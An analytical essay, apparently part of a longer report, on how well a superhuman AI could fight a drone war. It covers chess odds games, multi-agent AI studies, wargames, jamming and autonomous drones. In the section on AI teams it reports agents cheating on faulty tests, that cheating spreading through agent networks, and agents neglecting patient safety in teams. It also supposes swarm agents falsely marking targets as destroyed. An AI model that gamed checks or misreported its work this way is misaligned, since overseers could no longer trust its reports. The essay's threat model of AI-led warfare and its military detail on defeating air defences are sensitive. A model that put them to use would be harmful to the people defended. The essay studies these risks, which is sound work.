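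In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal describes playing against Stockfish 14, an engine rated about 3,550. The best human is rated about 2,850, and titotal estimated their own rating at about 1,100. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. Without its two bishops, Stockfish won two games and lost two. Without a rook, it won about 20 in a row before titotal managed a draw, and titotal needed about 30 more games to win one.

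The winning method was simply to trade pieces. Using the usual point values, a player with an extra queen starts with 39 points to 30, a lead of 30%. Exchanging the bishops and knights makes it 27 to 18, a lead of 50%, and leaves the engine fewer ways to set traps. titotal concluded that there is always some material disadvantage that intelligence can't overcome.

That may well be right, but the measured level applies only to Stockfish. Stockfish chooses its moves as if its opponent will reply perfectly, which is a poor way to play from a losing position against someone who makes mistakes. Versions of another engine, Leela, with neural networks trained for games at odds do much better. In November 2025, Leela played 31 slow games without a rook against club players and masters in Jerusalem, winning 18, drawing eight and losing five, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in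 Jerusalem* (2025). Leela played at blitz speed, on a home computer that ran up to 12 games at once.

Leela did even better when its opponents had less time. In blitz games with about three minutes a side, again without a rook, it won 39, drew 11 and lost nine against grandmasters from the world's top 50. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, lost such a match 9.5–4.5. In a later challenge, Leela gave up its queen in exchange for only a knight. Jeffery Xiong was the only master or grandmaster to beat it overall, by 20 to 14, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Adding one second per move to the clock lowered Leela's performance by over 100 rating points.

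The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that, at rook odds, the difference between blitz and slow play is about 600 rating points. If war is at all similar, superior planning would matter most when crews have only minutes to choose what to shoot, and less in decisions that people have weeks to make, such as what to build and where to put it.

These handicaps are also smaller than they look. By the usual point values, a player with an extra rook has 15% more material than the engine, and a player with a queen against a knight has 20% more. An engine outnumbered ten to one would have about a king, a knight and a pawn against a full set, and would lose to any competent player.

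Chess could easily understate what a superhuman AI would achieve. As titotal points out, the real world has secrets, new technology, defections and betrayal, all of which favour the more intelligent side. Chess players also take turns, so the engine can't act ten times while the human acts once. And the engine has to play from whatever position it is given, whereas an AI could delay a war until its odds improved.

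The chess comparison could also overstate what superhuman control adds. Engines train on huge numbers of games under the same rules they will face, but no one can train that way for a war that hasn't happened yet. A chess player moves one piece at a time, so most of a larger army is always waiting, whereas 100 extra interceptors can all attack at once. Chess also has no factories adding pieces during the game, and its pieces never jam, get lost or run out of fuel.

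### How well teams of AIs work together

All of these estimates assume that an AI can coordinate thousands of drones as planned. This is less certain if many copies of the AI share the work, because teams of today's AI models often behave worse than a single copy.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same jobs to a single AI agent and to a team of nine agents, one manager and eight programmers. One job was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to balance catching nearly every case against keeping costs down, and could not fully do both. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's.

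The main cause was diffusion of responsibility. Team members kept to their own part of the program, tested the whole less often, and were less likely to fix the problem when they noticed patients at risk. These differences accounted for 84% of the gap. Group chat and mutual review did not reliably help. Putting one agent in charge of safety and having the manager write down the safety requirements worked best.

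To study how cheating spreads, Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. In one set-up, 94% of agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid also planted one cheater in networks of 256 agents. Within three more rounds, 30% of agents were cheating, compared with 12% when honest agents posted warnings.

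A swarm with similar faults could lose much of the benefit of reassignment, which depends on accurate reports of what has been hit. Suppose the agents controlling the drones learned from one another to mark targets as destroyed without checking. If they wrongly marked 30 of 100 targets this way, no drone would go back for those 30.

But neither study measured skill at coordinating physical machines. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's Claude models and measured how the agents weighed safety against other goals. Vaid used only programming tasks, and the results varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, even after seeing a teammate's cheat succeed. The remedies also took little effort, and a superhuman AI could probably work them out for itself. It might not even need a team, and a single system that sees everything would have no teammates to leave a problem to.

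But greater capability alone may not remove the problem. The most capable model had the largest gap between team and single agent on the sepsis task, but the smallest on a second task, recommending news articles. Distance and broken radio links could also force one controller to split into many, each with only a partial view of the battle. The agents in both studies were in much the same position, since they shared no memory and knew of one another's work only through messages and files.

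## Reading wargames and exercises against swarms

Armed forces test their defences against swarms in computer simulations, tabletop wargames and live exercises. A simulation repeats a calculation many times, varying the chance events. In a tabletop wargame, people choose the moves, and rules or umpires decide what happens. A live exercise puts crews and equipment in the field but avoids real damage. Large events often combine all three.

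| | What is real | What someone has to assume | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer simulation | Only the arithmetic | Every input, and how both sides behave | How much luck matters, and which inputs change the result |
| Tabletop wargame | Human decisions | The result of each clash | What people try, and what they run short of |
| Live exercise | Crews, machines, weather and terrain | The damage, and often the enemy's behaviour | Whether people and equipment work together |

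A simulation covers only what its designers put in. *Adaptive Discrete Event Simulation for Analysis of Harpy Swarm Attack* (Cobb, 2011) models a ship crossing an area patrolled by Harpies, Israeli drones that home in on radar signals. Cobb ran 17 combinations of settings 100 times each, and the ship's speed was among the factors that most affected the number of hits. But the simulated ship had no weapons, which Cobb left for later versions, so the 1,700 runs can't show whether a real ship would survive. The Navy's earlier software could assess only one defensive weapon at a time.

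### The 2012 destroyer study

*UAV Swarm Attack* (Balbuena, Casserly and colleagues, 2012), a student team's study at the Naval Postgraduate School, describes an armed American destroyer approaching a foreign port alone. Eight drones attack it together at 250 kilometres an hour. Four are Harpies, and people steer the other four by radio.

The team built the model in a spreadsheet and ran it 500 times. The ship has a 40% chance of detecting each drone at 1,000 metres. If it misses the drone, it has a 50% chance at 500 metres and, if it misses again, a 60% chance at 250 metres. Two Phalanx guns, which are radar-guided and fire 20-millimetre shells very fast, engage detected drones between 750 and 250 metres away, with a 20% to 30% chance of success per attempt. Machine guns cover the last 500 metres, with a 10% to 15% chance per attempt. Any drone that survives has a 90% chance of hitting the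 ship.

Most often, four of the eight drones hit, and the average was 3.82 hits. With ten drones, the average rose to 5.4. The guns stopped about four drones in both cases, so most of the extra drones hit, much as the salvo equation predicts.

| Defences | Average hits from eight drones | Cost for 62 destroyers over 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| As modelled | 3.82 | – |
| Two more Phalanx guns | 2.50 | $816 million |
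| The guns, plus jamming of the radio-controlled drones | 1.56 | $1.84 billion |
| The guns and jamming, plus radar decoys against the Harpies | 1.12 | $2.86 billion |

The cost of preventing each hit rises with each step, from about $620 million for the extra guns to about $1.1 billion for the jamming and about $2.3 billion for the decoys. A laser and additional machine guns made almost no difference.

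Balbuena and colleagues also found that better guns helped more than better sensors, up to a point. A drone has a 12% chance (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4) of escaping detection at all three distances, so about one in eight would arrive unseen however good the guns were.

These results depend heavily on inputs that the team called placeholders, which it used because the real figures were secret. Even the time a Phalanx spends on each attempt is uncertain, since a table gives 1.25 seconds and the text gives half a second. A drone crosses the gun's zone in about seven seconds, which allows five or six attempts at 1.25 seconds each, or 14 at half a second.

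The team also left out most of the destroyer's other defences. It assumed that the ship would detect the drones too late to use its missiles or 5-inch gun, and that firing them near a port would endanger civilians. It left out the existing jammer and decoys because they were designed to defeat anti-ship missiles.

American destroyers in the Red Sea later faced drones in open water, with more time to react. In October 2023 the USS *Carney* fought missiles and drones for ten hours, which Pettyjohn and Campbell cite as the most intense combat for a US warship since the Second World War. Crews in the Red Sea used both their own missiles and the 5-inch gun. The Navy has since put a laser on one destroyer, the *Preble*, and Coyote interceptors on a few others. The 2012 average is therefore a poor estimate for a modern destroyer at sea, though it may still indicate the danger to one surprised close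 to shore.

### Wargames about Taiwan

Most published wargames with large numbers of drones concern a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Their designers have to write rules for a war that hasn't happened. CSIS (2023) used the landings at Normandy, Okinawa and the Falklands to estimate China's capacity to land troops, and weapons data to calculate how many ballistic missiles it would take to cover an airport. Most of its rules combined historical evidence with weapons data. No past landing shows what thousands of cooperating drones would do, so rules for swarms have to rely much more on weapons data and judgement.

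The US Air Force and RAND found in wargames that swarms of cheap, networked drones could be decisive in defending Taiwan, according to The War Zone's *Massive Drone Swarm Over Strait Decisive In Taiwan Conflict Wargames*. Taiwan News dates one of these games to 2020. A 2020 RAND report describes hundreds of such drones guiding American anti-ship missiles towards the invasion fleet, so much of the drones' value came from finding targets for other weapons.

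CNAS's *Swarms over the Strait* (2024), by contrast, concludes that China was better placed to use drones in such a war, because it already had a large and varied fleet and American drones would have to fly much farther. The two findings are compatible because the Air Force game gave the defenders a swarm, while CNAS looked at the drones each side actually had. CNAS also ran its tabletop exercise to generate ideas for using drones, not to test who would win.

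The CNAS exercise on Yonaguni and Mindanao the following year came closer to testing defences, but its attacks were scripted. None of these games shows how many drones it would take to defeat a defended base.

Some tabletop exercises are about decisions rather than combat. RAND and the Pentagon's counter-drone office ran one on drones intruding at Fort Bliss in Texas and Pearl Harbor in Hawaii, according to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Defending U.S. Military Bases Against Drones*. The designers drew on recent incidents, varied the drones' direction, height and distance, and tried not to steer players towards particular answers. An exercise like this can reveal that nobody knows who is allowed to order a shot, a problem that would not show up in a simulation.

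### Live exercises and weapons tests

In May 2025 Estonia hosted Hedgehog, an exercise with more than 16,000 troops from 12 NATO countries. According to a February 2026 Wall Street Journal column, about ten Ukrainian drone operators playing the enemy scored mock kills on 17 armoured vehicles and made about 30 other strikes in roughly half a day. A participant said the NATO troops had walked about openly and parked their vehicles without camouflage.

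Hedgehog is good evidence that experienced drone crews can inflict heavy losses on troops who have not adapted to drones. It is weaker evidence about the limits of human defence, because the winning side was also human and the losing side had neglected simple precautions. The number of kills also depends on how the umpires scored a hit. In Ukraine, many FPV drones fail to reach their targets, and some vehicles survive several hits.

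Weapons tests usually produce more impressive results. Epirus staged a demonstration in which its microwave weapon, Leonidas, disabled 49 drones at once, and Raytheon's reusable Coyote stopped swarms in testing. Applying either result to a war would require knowing how closely the drones flew together, whether they tried to evade the weapon and whether they had any shielding.

The Leonidas result is also weaker evidence than 49 separate successes would be. If each drone had been a separate trial, 49 successes without a failure would put the failure rate below about 6%, with 95% confidence. But one beam struck all the drones, so the engagement is closer to a single trial. One success is compatible, at the same confidence level, with a weapon that works only 5% of the time.

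Pettyjohn and Campbell argue that American tests create false confidence because they often use poor imitations of enemy drones and try out electromagnetic weapons under unrealistic conditions. The prototypes that passed American tests and then failed against Iranian drones support this argument. A live test is strong evidence that a weapon can work, but usually weak evidence of how often it will work against an enemy who has studied it.

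### How Millennium Challenge changed its own result

The best-documented example of rules shaping a result is Millennium Challenge 2002, a $250 million American exercise. It combined live and simulated forces and involved more than 13,500 personnel at 25 locations, according to U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*. "Blue" represented the United States, and "Red" represented a hostile force in the Persian Gulf. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded Red.

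Red struck first, with cruise missiles and small boats, and sank 16 warships in the simulation. It took about ten minutes to defeat the battle group, according to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024). The organisers then refloated the ships. Van Riper (2002), in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, a memo that the Pentagon partly declassified in 2024, reports that they ruled only four ships destroyed, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. They had worked backwards from the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF to continue the exercise". (JTF stands for joint task force.)

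Restarting the exercise was defensible. General Peter Pace pointed out that troops killed on the first day would otherwise have spent the next 13 days doing nothing, and the exercise had other things to test. The organisers' later interventions were the problem. From 29 July, the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and gave orders directly to Red's staff. Red had to switch on radars so that Blue could destroy them. When Blue could not gather enough strength to attack four islands, the organisers scripted a surrender on two of them. They also scripted the location of Red's commander, because Blue's sensors could not find him.

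Flaws in the model also favored Red in its opening victory. The model placed Blue's ships unrealistically close to Red's weapons, delayed Blue's intelligence, and didn't let Blue's missiles shoot down missiles launched from aircraft. But when a retired naval officer removed every hit by the air-launched missiles, Blue's losses fell by only one ship.

The opening strike is therefore still useful evidence that a surprise salvo could overwhelm a fleet near a hostile shore, though the number of ships sunk is unreliable. Blue's later success does not show that its methods worked, because the organisers had removed Red's ability to stop them.

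### What to check

The first thing to check in a wargame is who plays the attacker. In August 2025, 25 experts met at Syracuse University and spent two days planning an invasion of Taiwan from China's side. The exercise cast doubt on the scenarios that dominate American planning, with huge landings and early strikes on American bases, according to War on the Rocks' *A Wargame to Take Taiwan, from China's Perspective* (2025). Defence planners had probably been preparing for the attack they expected, and an exercise with a scripted attack may likewise test only the attack its designers expect.

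The attacker also needs freedom to innovate. Van Riper sent Red's most sensitive orders by courier and had control towers signal to aircraft with lights, so Blue had little to intercept. The exercise staff had expected Red to use mobile and satellite phones once Blue destroyed its main communications, and they accepted couriers and lights only after detailed briefings. If umpires allow only methods they already recognise, an exercise will miss much of what makes a clever opponent dangerous.

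Ammunition is easy to overlook. In Millennium Challenge, which was set in 2007, Blue's ships fired 117 missiles modeled as able to stop ballistic missiles, although the first 50 real ones were not due until 2008. Van Riper warned against drawing any conclusions from that apparent success. The 2025 CNAS exercise handled ammunition better because it began with many stocks already used up. A reader should check how many shots the defenders start with, how quickly crews reload and whether the attack continues the next day.

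Warning time can decide the result. In the 2012 destroyer study, drones cross the last 1,000 metres in about 14 seconds. Detecting them at 10 kilometres would have given the ship nearly two and a half minutes. Millennium Challenge gave Blue a different kind of warning, which a real enemy would not give, because the rules barred Red from starting major attacks between nine in the evening and nine in the morning.

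Finally, it helps to know what the sponsor stands to gain. A company that sells the weapon will choose a test the weapon can pass, and an armed service may want support for its next budget. Sponsors can also be attached to an idea. Millennium Challenge tested a concept for winning wars quickly, and its plan defined success as validating, refining, modifying or revising that concept, with no mention of rejecting it.

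### An attacker that plans better than people

None of these exercises had an attacker with superhuman planning. People planned the attacks, or the simulated drones followed fixed rules. RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise is closer in subject, but people wrote its scenario too. Computers did more of the planning in the simulations by Allen and by Walton and colleagues, which used that planning to improve the defence.

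An exercise could still show roughly how much better planning helps an attacker. Suppose 20 human teams each plan an attack by eight drones on the same simulated ship. The teams average four hits, and the best team gets seven. Some of the best team's success is probably luck, so the organisers run its plan another 500 times, and it averages six hits. Six is a better estimate than four for a superhuman attacker, since an AI could find the same plan. It might also find a better one, so six is not an upper limit.

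Organisers could go further by letting the attackers see the defence plan, pause the clock to think, or replay the battle until they find the defence's weak points. If the defence still held, that would be much stronger evidence than a victory over one hurried team.

A planner that searches a simulation thoroughly will exploit the simulation's errors as well as the defenders' weaknesses. For example, a plan that relied on Blue's inability to shoot down air-launched missiles in Millennium Challenge would have looked strong in the exercise but might have failed at sea. The organisers would therefore need to test the best plans against real crews and sensors before using them to measure the threat.

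## Testing whether jamming stops autonomous drones

Jamming stops a drone only if the drone needs a radio signal that the jammer can block. Most drones in Ukraine still need one for at least part of the flight, but more and more can finish an attack without it. How well jamming would work against a superhuman AI therefore depends on what its drones can still do after they lose contact.

### What a jammer attacks

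Drones commonly use three kinds of radio signal. The control link carries the pilot's commands to the drone, the video link carries the camera's picture back, and the drone uses satellite navigation signals to find its position. A jammer has to drown out the signal at the receiver. The control and navigation receivers are on the drone, which comes closer to the jammer as it attacks, while the video receiver is at the pilot's antenna, usually much farther away.

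Radio signals weaken with the square of distance. If the jammer and the transmitter have similar antennas and use the same frequencies,

jammer's strength ÷ signal's strength = (*P*ⱼ ÷ *P*ₛ) × (*d*ₛ ÷ *d*ⱼ)²

where *P*ⱼ and *P*ₛ are the powers of the jammer and the transmitter, and *d*ⱼ and *d*ₛ are their distances from the receiver. Suppose both transmit at 1 watt, with the pilot 10 kilometres from the drone and the jammer 1 kilometre away. The jammer is then 100 times as strong. If the drone's radio hops among 100 channels and the jammer has to cover them all, each channel gets a hundredth of the jammer's power and the advantage disappears.

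Satellite navigation is easier to jam because the satellites are far away. Each one sends the equivalent of about 500 watts from a height of about 20,000 kilometres. At the drone, the signal from a 1-watt jammer 50 kilometres away, with nothing in between, would be about 300 times as strong as the satellite's, though receivers can filter out a good deal of noise.

A drone's response to jamming depends on its programming, an officer whose unit helps protect Kyiv told Laichter and Moroziuk (2026) in *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*. Some drones fly on, while others turn back towards the last place where they had a stable signal. By switching the jammer on and off, his unit can keep the second type circling until it runs out of fuel. The unit also uses spoofing, sending false signals that the drone accepts as real. For a time, a fake command to reconnect to the operator made drones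 drop to the ground. Fake satellite signals can also make a drone miscalculate its position.

Attackers can make their signals harder to jam. Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026) reports that Russian guided bombs became much more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming, and that researchers attribute the improvement to better satellite navigation. Some drones now carry antennas that reduce interference from a jammer's direction.

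Russia also relays signals from drone to drone through a mesh network, in which each radio can pass data to several others. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) describes a September strike on a Kyiv business centre. The pilot steered a jet-powered Geran-5 by live video despite the city's jammers, while a second drone circled nearly 3 kilometres up and relayed the signal. The chain of relays starts at ground stations near the front or the border.

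Links can fail without jamming. Russia needed the mesh network partly because SpaceX had blocked its unauthorised Starlink terminals in February. In November, new speed limits on Starshield, SpaceX's satellite service for governments, disrupted Ukrainian helicopter crews and jet interceptors that hunt Shaheds. After three days, every mission that used the service had reportedly failed, according to Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. Human defenders depend on radio links too, and a superhuman AI would presumably attack those links.

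### Flying without a radio signal

The simplest alternative is a fibre-optic cable, which unwinds from a spool on the drone and carries both commands and video. It works in any weather that allows flight and a usable camera image. The usual range is 15 to 25 kilometres, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026), though RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026) mentions cables of up to 50 kilometres. The spool can weigh more than a kilogram, which leaves less capacity for explosives or batteries, and badly wound fibre can fail in flight.

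A Ukrainian military analyst told Ukrainska Pravda that fibre-optic drones made up no more than 15% of all drones along the front in January 2026. Their importance can exceed their share, however, and the Atlantic Council credits Russian ones with helping to make Ukraine's position in the Kursk region unsustainable before it withdrew in March 2025. Ukraine's procurement agency supplied 374,000 in 2025 and more than 92% of that number again by April 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year's fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026). The monthly rate therefore almost tripled, even though fibre had become two to six times as expensive. 404 Media's *War and data centers are driving up the cost of fiber optic* (2026) concludes that the drones are now much less cost-effective than they were.

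Inertial navigation needs no cable. Sensors measure the drone's acceleration and rotation, and a computer adds these up to estimate its position. Darkness and fog have no effect, but the errors add up too. If an accelerometer is wrong by a constant amount *b*, the error in position after *t* seconds is

½ × *b* × *t*²

An acceleration error of 0.001 metres per second squared, about a ten-thousandth of gravity, puts the drone 1.8 metres off after one minute and 180 metres off after ten. Simple sensors cost a few dollars but can have ten times that error, while the most accurate units cost tens of thousands. Cheap inertial navigation can guide a drone through a few minutes of jamming, but not for hours to a particular building.

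Map matching corrects these errors. A camera photographs the ground, and a computer compares the pictures with stored images to find the drone's position. Russia's Susanin system does this on the Geran-5 K5-K, a jet drone with a range of 1,000 kilometres, according to *Geran-5 K5-K and Russia's Bet on Susanin Jamming-Resistant Navigation* (Kryzhanivska, 2026). Russian sources claim it is accurate to within a few metres.

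Fog, heavy rain and darkness make Susanin much less effective, and it is almost useless over water, snowfields and steppe, which have few landmarks. If Susanin can't find a match at one checkpoint, the drone flies on to the next by inertial navigation. At 450 kilometres an hour, a drone whose last match was 22 kilometres from the target would arrive about 16 metres off, given the accelerometer error above. If fog prevented any match over the last 75 kilometres, it would be 180 metres off. Some older missiles match the height of the ground instead, which works better in darkness and bad weather but poorly over flat country.

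The idea is old, but the equipment has become far cheaper and lighter. Tomahawk missiles matched images in the 1980s, and the unit on Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile weighs about 20 kilograms, according to a 2026 study of Russia's autonomous weapons by the Ukrainian research group Molfar Intelligence Institute and the Ukrainian news outlet AIN. Susanin needs only a computer the size of a credit card. Such computers cost about $100, or 0.3% of the price of a $35,000 drone, according to Kryzhanivska's *Ukraine Drone Brief* of 5 December. Ukraine's defence ministry says the country's long-range drones also match camera images to stored maps, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026).

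### Automatic final approach and automatic choice of target

With the recognition software now in service, a person picks the target on a screen, and the software locks on and steers the drone into it even if the link fails. In Ukrainian drones, the software steers for the final several hundred metres, according to Litnarovych (2026), in *Ukraine is training AI to hunt Russian targets and offering the tech*. Jamming is often strongest over that distance. In 2024 a Ukrainian official said that the hit rates of manually flown drones had fallen to 30–50%, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*.

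Automatic final approach spread widely on short-range FPV drones in 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026, according to the website Trench Art. Russia had begun serial production of a drone with a similar system by May 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The battlefield AI revolution is not here yet*. No one seems to have published what share of drones have automatic final approach. The cheap computers used for map matching are powerful enough to run it, but it also needs a good camera, and thermal cameras for use in the dark are expensive. A Ukrainian pilot who had tested such software told Euromaidan Press that it had trouble with vehicles moving over rough ground.

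Drones that find and choose targets by themselves are much rarer. *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* (Euromaidan Press, April 2026) concluded from more than a dozen interviews that no drone yet combined navigation, detection, selection and attack without a pilot. That was out of date by 6 July, when Russian Molniya drones attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. The roughly six drones had cameras but no antennas, and none was transmitting, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation.

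Investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars, along with terrain images and code for recognising certain types of target. They believe that a person programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station and that its software then picked a specific object there, such as a propane tank.

Meduza reported in August that both sides were still experimenting with such drones and that only automatic final approach was widely used. On 2 December, Russian drones with "autonomous guidance" hit Kyiv, but that phrase could mean either map matching to fixed coordinates or software that selects a target. The attack is therefore weak evidence that drones that select their own targets have become common.

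Reliability is still a problem. A Ukrainian officer told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests the software regularly missed targets that human pilots could see. The founder of one company said its software identified Russian equipment with over 80% certainty, but that figure is the software's confidence score, not its hit rate. The Molfar and AIN study argues that large numbers of drones would make up for even a 25% error rate. If the errors are independent, the attacker would need only a third more drones to make up for them. But drones running the same software may make the same errors.

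### What still works against a drone that needs no signal

If jamming fails, the other defences have to stop more drones. Suppose 100 drones attack, jamming diverts 40, and the defenders can shoot down 50, so 10 get through. If the attacker makes jamming useless by spending an extra $100 on each drone, or $10,000 in total, 50 get through.

Guns, missiles, lasers and interceptor drones work against drones whether or not they use radio. Kryzhanivska reports that systems designed for jet-powered Shaheds could intercept the Geran-5 K5-K while it cruises, but it may reach 1,000 kilometres an hour in its final dive.

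Microwave weapons damage a drone's electronics directly, so they don't depend on the drone receiving a signal. But an antenna is one way for the energy to get in, so a drone without one may be somewhat harder to disable.

Dazzling a drone's camera with a bright light or hiding the target behind smoke can break the software's lock. The benefit depends mainly on whether the target can move. A Shahed-136 covers its last 500 metres in about ten seconds. Inertial navigation drifts very little in that time, so a drone blinded at that distance would probably still hit a transformer. A vehicle driving at 36 kilometres an hour would have moved 100 metres in the same time. To protect a fixed site, smoke would have to block the drone's view for much more of the approach, starting before the drone had found its target, and some thermal cameras can see through smoke.

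Decoys and camouflage are meant to fool a drone's recognition software. After Ukrainian drones struck Russian bomber bases in June 2025, Russia put tyres and different coats of paint on its aircraft so that they no longer matched the images stored in a drone. It is unknown how many drones this misled. A superhuman AI might train its software to ignore such tricks once it had seen them, but it could not easily correct drones already in the air and out of contact.

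### What jamming takes from a directing AI

A drone that loses its network can use only the plan it took off with and its onboard software. Jamming may therefore cut a drone off from the superhuman AI without stopping the drone. The table shows how this affects each of the five abilities in the earlier estimate of the value of superhuman control.

| Ability | What remains when the drone loses contact |
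|---|---|
| Assignment | The full plan, as it stood at launch |
| Reassignment | None, unless the drones can see or signal one another |
| Timing | Arrival on schedule, but no adjustment for losses elsewhere |
| Deception | Planned routes and decoys, but no response to the defenders' moves |
| Piloting | Whatever the onboard software can do |

In the worked example for that estimate, an AI-directed force that hit with half its drones needed 1.9 drones per target with instant reassignment and 4.4 without it. Jamming that only cut the network would therefore more than double the number of drones the attacker needed. The human-run force in the example, which hit with a quarter of its drones, needed 10.5 per target, so the AI would still have a considerable advantage. It would lose that advantage entirely only if jamming also halved its hit rate.

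Kyiv is a rough test, with humans instead of an AI directing the drones. In September, Russian pilots were steering drones onto chosen buildings. On 2 December, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president on defence technology, said that the city now had one jamming "dome" against satellite navigation and another against radio control. As a result, he said, autonomous drones were hitting Kyiv practically "at random", according to UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine's Electronic Warfare Defenses Can't Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* (2026). That day's attack still killed at least nine people and injured 49. This is consistent with the idea that jamming can prevent drones from being aimed without stopping them. However, Beskrestnov is part of the defence effort, and he gave no figures for the drones' accuracy before and after the jamming.

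Jamming weakens pre-planned attacks on fixed targets the least. Power stations and bridges don't move, so a superhuman plan against them is nearly as good at impact as it was at launch. But according to the Molfar and AIN study, a drone without a link can attack only known coordinates unless it can recognise targets by itself. A Shahed-136 takes more than three hours to fly 600 kilometres, long enough for gun crews and air-defence launchers to move. Defenders who jam the network and keep moving would therefore make the AI's plan go out of date.

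How much the AI loses also depends on how much computing a drone can carry. Davis estimates that an Nvidia H100, a powerful data-centre chip, and a spare battery would add only about 1.5 kilograms, but that a drone could power the chip for only about ten seconds. The ten-second figure seems too pessimistic. The chip draws up to 700 watts, which a 0.2 kilowatt-hour FPV battery could supply for 17 minutes if the drone stayed on the ground. Running the chip in flight would roughly halve the drone's endurance. A Shahed's engine could easily power the chip.

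Price is a firmer limit. An H100 costs tens of thousands of dollars, so it would make little sense on a $500 FPV drone and would nearly double the cost of a Shahed. The largest AI models also need many such chips. An ordinary attack drone would therefore probably carry a much smaller model than the one directing the war.

A small model can still be excellent at a narrow task, as the Delft racing drone showed. A superhuman AI would presumably train the onboard software itself, so jammed drones would still benefit from its engineering skill. But a small model would probably be unable to understand an unfamiliar situation, such as a new kind of decoy or a defence that had moved.

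The AI could also put better computers on a few drones and let them direct the rest over short-range links, which are hard to jam from a distance. If two drones 100 metres apart transmit at a tenth of a watt, a jammer 10 kilometres away needs 1,000 watts to match their signal, but a jammer 1 kilometre away needs only 10. Jamming would therefore break up the group most easily near the target, after the drones had done much of their coordinating. The defenders could also try to shoot down the lead drones first, if they could identify them.

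A swarm may not need radio links. Silveria, Marques de Araujo and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized UAV Swarms for Ground Target Protection in GPS- and Communication-Denied Environments*, tested three small quadcopters that exchanged no messages and had no satellite navigation. They circled a moving ground vehicle, each adjusting its speed to stay evenly spaced between its neighbours. When a fourth quadcopter approached, they surrounded it and closed in. The method needs no central controller and keeps working if the group loses a member. But the laboratory's tracking system supplied positions that real drones would have to measure, and the vehicle moved at no more than 0.36 metres a second. The experiment shows that simple coordination can survive jamming, but it doesn't establish whether hundreds of fast drones could coordinate this way in smoke.

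Fibre-optic drones are the main exception, because the cable can connect them to a computer of any size on the ground. An AI could keep full control of them within about 50 kilometres of its launch sites, however heavily the defenders jammed.

Jamming the video link should also slow the AI's learning between attacks, since it would not see why its drones had missed, but it might get feedback in other ways. The analyst Ivan Luzghin, whom Kryzhanivska cites, counted 60 to 65 jet drones sent against Kyiv in daylight over 48 hours. He thinks Russia is using the city to calibrate its guidance software and learns what the drones hit from videos that residents post online. A simpler explanation for the daylight raids may be that cameras need light. But if Luzghin is right about the videos, defenders would have to restrict footage of the damage as well as jam radio signals.

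## Comparing the speed of adaptation on each side

A jammer works until the attacker changes the drone's radio, and then the defenders have to change the jammer. A countermeasure cycle begins when one side introduces a new weapon or tactic and ends when the other has widely fielded an effective answer. Davis compares this contest to the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, where Alice has to run as hard as she can just to stay in the same place. A superhuman AI might adapt so much faster than human defenders that they would always be preparing for the previous attack.

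How much faster depends on which parts of the cycle it can speed up. The defenders, or whichever side has to respond, must get through seven stages:

- noticing that something has changed, for example that fewer drones are falling;
- diagnosing the cause;
- designing an answer;
- testing it;
- manufacturing enough of it;
- distributing it to the units that need it;
- training crews to use it.

Diagnosis and design are mostly thinking, so an AI would probably save the most time there. The last three stages depend much more on factories, roads and people.

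### Four rounds in Ukraine

Before 2024, Russian jammers brought down large numbers of Ukrainian FPV drones by cutting the control link, according to *Speed and Risk* (Schwennesen, Hardy and Remler, 2026), which draws on visits to Ukrainian workshops. In spring 2024, Ukrainian programmers distributed software that encrypted the link and switched channels. It ran on civilian parts that soldiers already had, so nobody needed to build a new radio. Russian units then began jamming the video link, a problem that Ukraine had only partly solved two years later. Russia could have had similar software first. A Russian developer had identified the need for encrypted radio by 2023, but procurement officials initially derided the system he built.

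Fibre-optic drones took longer to spread. Ukrainian developers demonstrated one to their military in 2022, but it wasn't interested, partly because a 10-kilometre spool cost about $3,000 (Euromaidan Press, *Ukraine scrambles to counter new Russian fiber optic drone threat*, 2024). Russia began using them in spring 2024 (CEPA, *A new and more deadly drone on Russia's battlefields*), and *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* (Sutea, 2026) dates their first use at scale to that August, in Kursk. A year later, Ukraine's commander-in-chief conceded that Russia was still ahead (Euromaidan Press, *China's fiber optics just made Ukraine's drone advantage disappear*, 2025).

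Engineers at Technohawk, a Ukrainian manufacturer, blamed the delay on the difficulty of scaling up production, and said in July 2025 that they could catch up within a few months (Roche, *A Revolution in Drone Warfare*). Ukraine later fielded fibre-optic drones in large numbers, but copying a weapon is easier than stopping it. *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force* (Axe, 2026) reports that most Russian FPV drones now use fibre, so Ukraine has probably not found a defence good enough to make Russia abandon it.

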